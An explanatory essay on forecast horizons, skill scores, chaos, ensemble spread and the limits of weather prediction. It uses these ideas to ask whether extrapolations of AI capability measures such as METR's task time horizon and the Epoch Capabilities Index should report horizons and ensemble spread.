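# Forecast horizons and ensemble spread in weather prediction, and whether AI capability forecasts should report them

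## What is a forecast horizon, and why ask for one in AI forecasting?

A forecast horizon is the distance into the future at which a forecast stops being good enough to use. The idea comes from meteorology. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* applies it to ecology and traces it back at least to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who linked how well one can predict the weather to how far ahead one predicts it. Weather services now measure their horizons by checking many old forecasts against what happened.

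They also tell the public roughly where the limits lie. *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a page for school pupils from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, puts a five-day forecast at about 90 percent accurate and a seven-day forecast at about 80 percent. A forecast for ten days or more is right about half the time. The page does not define "right", which a meteorologist would want it to do, but it teaches pupils to trust day ten less than day five.

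Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often extend a line through past results on a chart. The best-known chart comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) plots the length of the software tasks that models could complete against the models' release dates. It fits one growth rate to six years of data and projects that models will manage tasks that take a person a month of working time at some point between mid-2028 and mid-2031, three to six years ahead. The paper calls the extrapolation naive and warns that the trend might change. It gives a range of arrival dates, but that range does not show how accurate such extrapolations tend to be after one year and after five.

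People often share METR's chart without its caveats. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it, and reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called the underlying benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such extrapolations far exceed what AI does in real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, they give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI reports from its internal use, and 41 times Google's. Part of this dispute is about whether benchmark tasks resemble real ones, which a forecast horizon would not settle. The rest is about how far to extrapolate the trend, and a horizon might help with that.

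### Lead time, reference forecasts and skill

Suppose a forecaster predicts today that tomorrow's high will be 75 °F. The lead time, which is the time between when a forecast is issued and the time it is about, is one day. If tomorrow's high turns out to be 77 °F, the error is 2 degrees. Whether that is good depends on how well someone could have done without any meteorology. If the average high for the date is 68 °F, someone who just predicted the average would have missed by 9 degrees.

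The looked-up average is a reference forecast, the simple forecast that a better one must beat. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training text for meteorologists, describes it as one that usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists to the checking of forecasts, lists the common choices: random chance, persistence (the assumption that nothing changes from the latest observation) and climatology, the range of values that a weather variable usually takes at a given place and season. Skill is then how much more accurate a forecast is than the reference forecast. A usual way to write it is

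skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the reference forecast)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that is only as accurate as the reference has a skill of 0. Tomorrow's forecast would score 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78, though one day is too little to judge a forecaster on. Accuracy can rise simply because the weather has become easier to forecast, as in a settled month. The reference forecast also improves in such a month, so measuring skill against it accounts for the easier conditions.

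Forecast errors grow with lead time. According to Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, the US government's main forecast centre predicts the daily high with an average error of 3 to 4 °F three or four days ahead, and 5 to 6 °F seven days ahead.

Those are averages over many days, and some days are harder to forecast than others. To find out which, weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that use different plausible starting points or models. Five members might put tomorrow's high at 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77 °F, and the high ten days from now at 58, 66, 71, 77 and 83 °F. The spread, usually given as a standard deviation, measures how far the members differ from each other. In this example it is about 1.5 °F for tomorrow and about 9 °F for ten days from now. If past spreads have matched past errors, a wide spread means that particular forecast is likely to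 be less accurate.

Checking this takes a record longer than the working life of most forecasting systems, so forecasters also make hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates that use only what people knew then. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran five-member ensembles for dates across the previous 20 years, alongside its live ensemble of 51 members, and used them to find and remove the model's systematic errors.

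### Skill horizons and tolerance horizons

The phrase "forecast horizon" covers two quantities, and they can differ by weeks or, for other subjects, by decades.

A skill horizon is the lead time at which a forecast stops being measurably better than the reference forecast. Buizza and colleagues use climatology as the reference and a strict statistical test for "measurably". They found a skill horizon of 23 days for the temperature about 1.5 km above the northern hemisphere, in fields with detail down to about 170 km. That is more than twice as long as ten days, the lead time at which NOAA tells pupils a forecast is right half the time. The figures differ partly because air temperature aloft is easier to predict than the weather in one town, and partly because a forecast can beat climatology slightly and still be useless. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that skill close to the horizon is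 very small and that few users may be able to exploit it.

A tolerance horizon is the lead time at which a forecast's expected error exceeds a limit the user has set. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* uses this definition, with a threshold of "forecast proficiency" below which predictions are not good enough. According to Penn State's figures, American temperature forecasts are good enough for about four days if the user can accept an average error of 4 °F, and for a week if the user can accept 6 °F. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so a tolerance horizon is meaningless without a stated tolerance, just as a skill horizon is meaningless without a named reference.

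For temperature, the tolerance horizon usually comes first. A user who can accept errors as large as those of the seasonal average never reaches it, because they can plan from that average for any date. UGA Extension's *How far out can we forecast the weather* gives the example of a wedding three months away. No forecaster can say whether it will rain that day, but climatology can still help the family decide whether to rent a tent.

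The gap between the two horizons can be very large for a quantity that keeps growing. For example, a quantity might double every year while a forecaster expects it to double every two years. The obvious reference forecast is "no change". After six years the quantity has doubled six times, while the forecaster expected three doublings and the reference none. Measured in doublings, the forecaster's error is half that of the reference, which gives a skill of 0.5. The skill is the same at every lead time, so this forecast has no skill horizon. But the forecast is too low by a factor of eight after six years and by a factor of 32 after ten. For anyone who needs the answer to within a factor of two, it stops being useful after year two.

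### Chaotic systems and non-stationary ones

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states eventually lead to quite different outcomes, even though the same rules govern both. Forecasters never know the starting state exactly, so small initial errors grow and limit how far ahead they can predict in detail. The atmosphere is the standard example.

A non-stationary system is one whose averages, variability or rate of change shift over time. This makes the past a poor sample of the future, and both the forecasting model and the reference forecast can go out of date.

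A system can be chaotic or non-stationary without being both. A computer model of the atmosphere with fixed sunlight and greenhouse gases is chaotic, but its long-run averages don't change. A savings account whose interest rate the bank changes from time to time is non-stationary but not chaotic, because a one percent error in the opening balance is still a one percent error at the end.

Measures of AI capability are non-stationary. The research group Epoch AI examined four of them in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence that three had sped up. A pair of separate straight lines described those three best, with the steeper line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. To choose among eight candidate curves, the group used what a meteorologist would call hindcasts, fitting each curve to the earlier data and scoring it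 on the later data. The longest lead time in that test was twelve months.

### Two measures of AI capability

A forecast needs a definite quantity to predict, and AI capability is harder to measure than temperature. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Models fail nearly all of the tasks at first and pass nearly all of them a few years later, after which their scores are too similar to distinguish them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, a METR researcher says the organization's time-horizon measure is meant to provide a vertical axis that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark.

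METR's axis is human working time. For the original version Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds (one asks which of four files is a shell script), and among the longer ones is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one person's 30 minutes and another's 120 make 60. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Then each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

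probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. Fitting the curve gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time. METR calls it the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and a β of 1, a model whose h is one hour would succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour ones.

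Two numbers fix the whole curve, so the 80 percent figure that METR also publishes is not an independent measurement. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, points out that a model's 80 percent figure can, oddly, go down when the model gets better at the longest tasks.

On a logarithmic scale, h has risen in a nearly straight line. Kwa and colleagues put its doubling time at about seven months, and METR's later work puts it lower. Equal steps on that scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks values above 16 hours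 as unreliable on the task set METR introduced in January 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses newer and harder tasks.

METR's "time horizon" measures AI capability, not how far ahead anyone can forecast, so "task time horizon" is a safer name. It also isn't how long a model can work alone; METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If someone predicts today that the best task time horizon a year from now will be 200 hours, the forecast's lead time is one year and 200 hours is the predicted value, like the 75 °F in the weather forecast.

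The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), involves no human timing. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

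expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models. To go from an expected score of 20 percent to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more index points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, which is equally difficult on this scale.

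Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two with a 90 percent interval. The units and the zero point are arbitrary, as with degrees Fahrenheit, so a model at 150 is not "15 percent more capable" than one at 130. Errors in ECI forecasts are measured in points, while errors in forecasts of the task time horizon are measured as factors, so a tolerance for one does not translate directly into a tolerance for the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists simple forecasts of future capabilities and the detection of sudden accelerations among the index's uses.

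### The question

Anyone can extend a line through either measure to 2030 or beyond. Should people who publish such forecasts also state a horizon, meaning the lead time at which earlier forecasts of the same kind stopped beating a simple reference or began to miss by more than a reader can accept? And should they show the spread of an ensemble instead of a single line? Meteorologists can test their answers on decades of daily weather, but AI forecasters have only a few years of data, from a field whose pace has already changed at least once. It is unclear whether a horizon based on so short a record would keep readers from trusting an extended line too far ahead or would only make a guess look like a measurement.

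## Why can weather not be forecast in detail beyond a few weeks?

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state grow until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season would be. Some error is unavoidable because instruments are imperfect and weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in coverage.

Edward Lorenz came across this growth by accident. He was running a simple weather model on an early computer and restarted it with numbers from a printout, which showed fewer digits than the computer stored. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* gives the example of .506127, which became .506. In Lorenz's account, quoted in Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, the difference between the old run and the new one doubled about every four days. By some point in the second month, the two runs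 no longer resembled each other.

### How errors double

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a system of only three equations, which describe a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. The fluid circulates one way for a while and then reverses, at irregular intervals. Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in one of the variables almost exactly determined the height of the next. He idealised the relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1:

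next M = 2M, if M is below ½

next M = 2 − 2M, if M is above ½

There is no chance in this rule. But if someone measures a starting value of 0.200 as 0.201, this happens:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Forecast | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.804 | 0.392 | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.864 | 0.272 | 0.544 | 0.912 |
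| Error | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.256 | 0.512 |

The error doubles at every step, and after nine steps the forecast is useless. Lorenz concluded that no method could predict the weather in the sufficiently distant future unless it started from exact knowledge of the present. He could not say how distant that was for the real atmosphere, writing that "it could be a few days or a few centuries."

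The answer depends on how fast errors double and how much room they have to grow. Suppose the initial error is E₀ and it doubles every τ days. After t days it is E₀ · 2^(t/τ). It stops growing at the saturation error, E_sat, which is the typical error of a forecaster who picks a realistic state of the atmosphere at random. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the horizon:

horizon = τ · log₂(E_sat ÷ E₀)

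The logarithm is the number of doublings between the initial error and saturation. *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 1 to 1.5 days for operational forecasts. If the doubling time is 1.5 days and the initial error is 1 percent of saturation, the error doubles 6.6 times before it saturates, so the horizon is about 10 days.

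Better measurements extend the forecast horizon less than one might expect. Halving the initial error lets it double one more time before it saturates, which adds 1.5 days. Making the error ten times smaller adds 5 days. A horizon of 30 days allows for 20 doublings, so the initial error would have to be about one millionth of its saturation level.

The formula roughly reproduces the timing of Lorenz's accident. Rounding .506127 to .506 makes an error of .000127. If the variable ranged over about one unit, the error could double 13 times before it was as large as that range. At four days per doubling, this takes 52 days, which is in the second month.

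The formula is approximate because error growth slows near saturation. Replacing E_sat with the largest error a user can accept gives a tolerance horizon. Someone who can accept errors only up to a quarter of saturation loses the last two doublings, so their horizon is 7 days instead of 10.

### Why better observations stop helping

This formula sets no absolute limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, because each halving of the initial error adds another 1.5 days. Six years later, Lorenz argued that this is wrong for the atmosphere, and that better observations can extend forecasts only by a finite total, however accurate the observations become.

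Weather cannot be forecast in detail beyond a few weeks because errors in small motions of the air grow quickly and spread to larger ones, as Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Atmospheric motions range from storm systems 1,000 km across to the clouds inside them and the small eddies inside the clouds. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Motions of different sizes also affect each other, so an error in the eddies soon becomes an error in the clouds and later in the storm.

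Palmer gives an example with round numbers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model with perfect observations can forecast storm systems seven days ahead, and its owners buy a computer that can handle boxes half as wide. The remaining errors are now confined to smaller motions. If errors in these motions double twice as fast, the improvement is worth only half of seven days. The next halving is worth a quarter, and so on:

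7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even if a weather model's grid boxes were infinitely small, its forecasts would last only 14 days. Palmer calls this limit the real butterfly effect. Lorenz's three equations of 1963 do not have this limit, because they contain no small motions that could disturb larger ones.

The ratio of one half is only an illustration. The real ratio depends on how the energy of the wind is divided among motions of different sizes, which meteorologists describe with an energy spectrum. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of a motion halves, and let E(k) be the energy at that wavenumber. An eddy has a size of about 1/k and a speed of about √(k·E(k)), so the time it takes to turn over is about

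size ÷ speed = 1 ÷ √(k³ · E(k))

An error at one scale needs roughly this long to spoil the next larger scale. In three-dimensional turbulence E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), which makes the time proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of size then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Adding up the times for all the scales, down to infinitely small ones, gives

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

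An error that starts in the smallest eddies therefore takes at most 2.7 times as long to spoil the forecast at the largest scale as an error that starts just below that scale. With this ratio, Palmer's figure of 14 days would be about 19 days.

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−3), k cancels out and the time is the same at every scale. The sum is then 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit, so better observations would keep extending the forecast horizon. The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. Hakim and colleagues give −3 for the large scales and −5/3 for the smaller ones, and Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, put the change at a wavelength of about 400 km. Observing finer detail should therefore extend the horizon steadily down to a few hundred kilometres, and by less and less below that.

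Lorenz (1975) roughly estimated in *Climatic Predictability* that errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days. If that growth did not slow down, the temperature error would reach two degrees by day four, four by day seven and eight by day ten. Lorenz inferred an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

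The equations that govern air flow are deterministic, so a forecaster who knew the starting state exactly could in principle predict the weather forever. But with any error, however small, the forecast lasts only a finite time. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that the equations have this property.

### Where the two weeks come from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument about scales. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) points out that it came from the Mintz-Arakawa model, a computer model of the global atmosphere in the mid-1960s, although people usually credit it to Lorenz's 1969 work. Jule Charney and colleagues published it in 1966. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* recounts that they based it on errors that doubled every five days. At that rate, errors double only 2.8 times in two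 weeks, so the formula above implies an initial error of about a seventh of saturation.

Lorenz's 1969 model gave a similar figure, 16.8 days, for the largest scales. Its method was very different, following tiny errors that begin in small eddies and double very quickly at first. Neither result confirms the assumptions behind the other. With a modern doubling time of 1.5 days, an initial error of one-seventh of saturation would ruin a forecast in about four days.

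Lorenz's model also has known flaws. The main objection, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that the model uses equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasises results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, note that it also leaves out friction and the process by which storms draw energy from temperature differences. Lorenz later acknowledged this.

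Newer estimates come from more realistic models. In a typical experiment, researchers run a model twice from almost identical starting states, treat one run as the truth, and see how long the other stays close to it. Vonich and Hakim summarise the results of this work. When Falko Judt ran global models detailed enough to represent large thunderstorms directly, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

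Other models give much longer times. An Encyclopedia.pub entry mentions an extended version of a simple 1965 model in which errors take about 100 days to saturate. But a forecast can stop being useful long before its errors saturate, and a simple model may lack the small, fast motions that matter most here.

The limit also depends on the quantity being forecast. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a smooth field about 5.5 km up that shows the large-scale flow. The limit is one to two days for rain from thunderstorms and one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone. It also varies from day to day. Palmer describes two weeks as an average, with the limit longer in some states of the atmosphere and shorter in others.

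### How much room is left for improvement

Meteorologists distinguish two limits. Practical predictability is how far ahead they can forecast with the observations and models they have. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could forecast with a perfect model and almost perfect observations. Better technology can extend only the practical limit.

Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, measured both with the same yardstick. They ran small ensembles of a physics-based model from 12 starting times, first with realistic initial errors and then with smaller ones. They took the horizon to be the moment when the difference between runs, measured as energy, reached half of its saturation value. For the large-scale weather of the middle latitudes they found:

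| Situation | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) | 7 days |
| Perfect model, today's initial errors | 8.5 days |
| Perfect model, almost no initial error | 13 days |

Their 13 days is shorter than Judt's 17 partly because they count the days until errors reach half of saturation, while Judt counts the days until errors stop growing. The 23-day skill horizon in the previous section is longer still, partly because ensembles average out some of the random error.

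These experiments also show that the simple formula fails near the intrinsic limit. Craig and Selz found that forecasts reach that limit once initial errors fall to about a tenth of today's, a gain of 4.5 days. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, the formula predicts a similar gain of 5 days. But it also predicts another 5 days from the next tenfold reduction in error, which would add almost nothing.

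Most of the possible gain comes from a better starting state, which does not necessarily require more instruments. ECMWF's forecasts gained 1.1 days by one measure of accuracy between 2002 and 2018. Forecasts made for the same years with one fixed system gained only 0.3 days, so Craig and Selz attribute about a quarter of the improvement to the observing network. They see the largest opportunity in data assimilation, which combines observations with a recent forecast to estimate the atmosphere's current state.

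### Have AI weather models broken the limit?

AI weather models learn to predict the weather from past data instead of solving the equations of air flow. They are usually trained on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They now beat the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy and run far faster. Some researchers have used them to question the two-week limit.

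Vonich and Hakim did so with GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. They ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state for a date in 2020 and compared it with what had happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work out how changing each number in the starting state would change the error. They adjusted the state to reduce the error, repeated this up to 100 times, then extended the forecast by three days and adjusted the state again. They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year.

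The adjustments were small, about the size of the usual uncertainty in such data, but they reduced the mean squared error of the ten-day forecast by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. Most of these runs adjusted the state to fit 14 days of weather. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended this to 32 days, which required calculating with more digits. Those forecasts passed a common test of usefulness until day 27.5 and showed statistically detectable skill until day 33.

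Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to find the starting state. They claim that such starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good forecast of the real atmosphere for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly.

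The argument works only if the adjusted states are closer to the truth. They might be slightly wrong in a way that cancels out GraphCast's mistakes, or that happens to produce the right forecast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, because a state closer to the truth should improve the forecasts of any good model. Pangu-Weather's errors fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather cannot use everything in GraphCast's starting states, but Vonich and Hakim still conclude that the adjustments partly correct for errors in GraphCast.

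Vonich and Hakim's follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case further. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting times. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model with 36.7 million, still removed 71 percent of the error at day ten. The likely explanation is that many different small changes can steer a chaotic model towards a known outcome, since so small a correction is unlikely to have repaired GraphCast's physics.

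They then kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The benefit to GraphCast from the starting state alone dropped from 79 to 31 percent, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 percent. So some of the correction is probably real, but much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now write that these results raise uncertainty about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

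The other objection is that AI models may lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny differences that limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023, in an experiment that Palmer describes. They ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, first with a typical difference and then with one 1,000 times smaller. The smaller differences grew very fast at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's 1969 argument predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. Craig and Selz have since run the test on five more AI models, including GraphCast. A model that lacks the butterfly effect can be made to follow the weather for a month even if the real atmosphere is not that predictable.

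Vonich and Hakim accept that GraphCast lacks this fast early growth, but suggest that the growth may matter little for large-scale weather, because AI models forecast so well without it.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point. The study used Lorenz 96, a miniature atmosphere with known equations and a butterfly effect. Its 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather, and its 256 fast ones represent small eddies. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of fine detail removed. The networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, showed no butterfly effect, yet they forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than the networks trained on the full data.

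This explains how an AI model can forecast the weather well but misrepresent how predictable it is. A network trained on data without fine detail learns the average influence of small eddies but not their rapid error growth. In the miniature atmosphere, large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in such a network than in the real system. GraphCast's lack of a butterfly effect is therefore not evidence that the atmosphere lacks one.

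Pangu-Weather, which has versions with time steps from one hour to 24 hours, shows the same trade-off. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but has no butterfly effect. The one-hour version has error growth that resembles the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. They caution that this error growth may not be the true butterfly effect, and that an AI model is not necessarily wrong wherever it differs from a physics-based one.

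Any forecast horizon calculated from a model is probably too long, because it leaves out the sources of error that the model does not represent. The same would apply to a horizon calculated from a model of AI progress.

Newer AI models, which produce ensembles directly, have not clearly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and concluded that the AI models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from one starting date, in June 2021, and three of the four models started with small-scale differences already near saturation, so those differences had little room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, started well below that level, and its differences did not grow as expected.

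AI models can also run far beyond two weeks, but this doesn't mean they can forecast that far ahead. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight of them for a simulated year. In some, values grew without limit, the seasons disappeared or spurious small-scale energy built up. The stable models each produced their own distinct weather for the whole year, which need not match the weather that will occur. They also smoothed away noise that the researchers added to the inputs, so the damping of small disturbances that keeps them stable may also suppress the butterfly effect.

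A more direct test, which Vonich and Hakim mention as future work, would be to start a detailed physics-based model from their adjusted states. If that model also followed the real weather past day 20, the two-week limit would be hard to defend. A failure would leave the question open, because the states are partly fitted to GraphCast's own errors.

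## How is a weather ensemble built, and how is its spread checked?

A weather service builds an ensemble by running its model many times from slightly different estimates of the present weather, usually with small random changes to the model as well. It checks the spread by comparing many past ensembles with the weather that followed. ECMWF has run an ensemble since 1992. Twice a day, the current version produces 51 forecasts of the next 15 days on a grid of about 9 km. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the method.

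### Choosing the starting points

Data assimilation first produces the analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. One ensemble member, the control, starts from the analysis itself, and the other 50 start from altered versions of it.

The hard part is choosing the alterations. ECMWF tried random ones in the 1980s, but the forecasts stayed too similar to be useful (Buizza and Richardson, 2017, *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*). Most small disturbances to the atmosphere hardly grow. Suppose 1,000 numbers described the atmosphere (ECMWF's model has around a billion) and only ten independent kinds of disturbance grew. A random disturbance would be a mixture of all 1,000 kinds, so only about a tenth of its size (the square root of 10/1,000) would go into the ten that grow.

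American forecasters tried combining the forecasts they had issued over the previous two days into an ensemble. This worked reasonably well for forecasts more than a week ahead, but for forecasts of the next few days, the oldest members were too out of date.

ECMWF's solution was to search for the disturbances that grow fastest. Let x be a small disturbance to the starting state, and let Mx be what it turns into after 48 hours, according to a simplified version of the model in which doubling x doubles Mx. Then

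growth = size of Mx ÷ size of x

where size is a measure of energy. The disturbance with the highest growth is the leading singular vector. The next one has the highest growth among disturbances independent of the leading one, and so on. ECMWF calculates 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, and five more for each of several areas around tropical cyclones. Each member receives its own random mixture of them.

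Without this search, a small spread would be hard to interpret. The weather might be easy to predict that day, or none of the 50 alterations might have included the kind of error in the analysis.

Singular vectors identify errors that would grow quickly, but they don't show which errors the analysis is likely to have. To estimate those, ECMWF repeats the analysis 50 times, in a procedure called an ensemble of data assimilations. Each time, it adds random noise to the observations, about as large as their usual errors, and slightly varies the model. This procedure would be enough on its own if it captured every source of error, but ECMWF reports that it has not yet been enough in experiments without singular vectors, so ECMWF uses both.

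The 50 extra analyses finish too late for the forecast. ECMWF therefore takes six-hour forecasts from the previous set and shifts them so that their average matches the newest analysis:

start of member k = state k + (analysis − average of the 50 states) + mixture of singular vectors

Since May 2026, the shift has applied only to features larger than about 250 km, and smaller features come straight from the 50 states. ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* says this change should make tropical cyclones more realistic at the start of the forecast.

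ECMWF chooses the size of the singular-vector mixture by experiment, aiming for the spread to match the typical error over many cases (Leutbecher 2010, *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*). Some of the agreement between spread and error therefore comes from this tuning, so a good match on average is weaker evidence for the method than it would be without tuning.

### Adding errors in the model

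Members that differ only in their starting points share all of the model's errors. If the model produces too little rain from thunderstorms, every member will be too dry, and the spread will not reflect that error. Such an ensemble has the right spread only if the model is perfect.

Craig and Selz give a forecast horizon of 8.5 days for a perfect model with today's starting errors and 7 days for ECMWF's real forecasts. An ensemble that varied only the starting state would have the spread of the perfect model but the errors of the real forecasts.

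ECMWF's ensemble made no allowance for model error until October 1998. Adding one improved the spread at all lead times, especially in the tropics, according to Buizza and Richardson. A weather model cannot represent individual clouds or gusts, so it relies on approximate formulas for their combined effect. The 1998 scheme multiplied the output of these formulas by random factors. Since November 2024, ECMWF has instead varied 27 uncertain quantities inside the formulas, such as those for clouds, radiation and the drag of mountains on the wind. Each quantity varies in random patches thousands of kilometres across that last from days to weeks. For example, one member might have slightly too much convection over western Europe for a few days, while another has too little.

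Random changes to a model can make it less realistic even as they improve the ensemble's spread. Leutbecher reports in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* that the 1998 scheme made rain of more than 30 mm in six hours about three times as frequent in the tropics as in the unaltered model. The scheme still improved the forecast probabilities. ECMWF later revised it to reduce the excess rain.

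These changes also stay close to one model's formulas, so they miss errors caused by the model having the wrong form. One remedy is to combine different models, as climate scientists also do, but this does not guarantee the right spread. When Leutbecher pooled the ensembles of four weather services for the winter of 2008/09, the combined ensemble had too much spread for about the first five days of the forecast.

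Buizza and Richardson say that about ten members are enough for a good ensemble average. Going from 10 to 50 clearly improves the forecast probabilities, and going beyond 50 helps mainly with rare events.

### Does the spread match the error?

Nobody can check the spread of a single forecast, because the weather happens only once. The tests use averages over many forecasts.

In a reliable ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose that the M members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, which has variance σ². The average of the members differs from the centre of the distribution with variance σ²/M, because it is an average of only M draws. The outcome differs from the centre with variance σ². The error of the ensemble mean combines the two:

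expected squared error = σ² + σ²/M = ((M + 1)/M) · σ²

The variance of the M members, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, estimates σ². So over many forecasts, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should equal (M + 1)/M times the mean ensemble variance.

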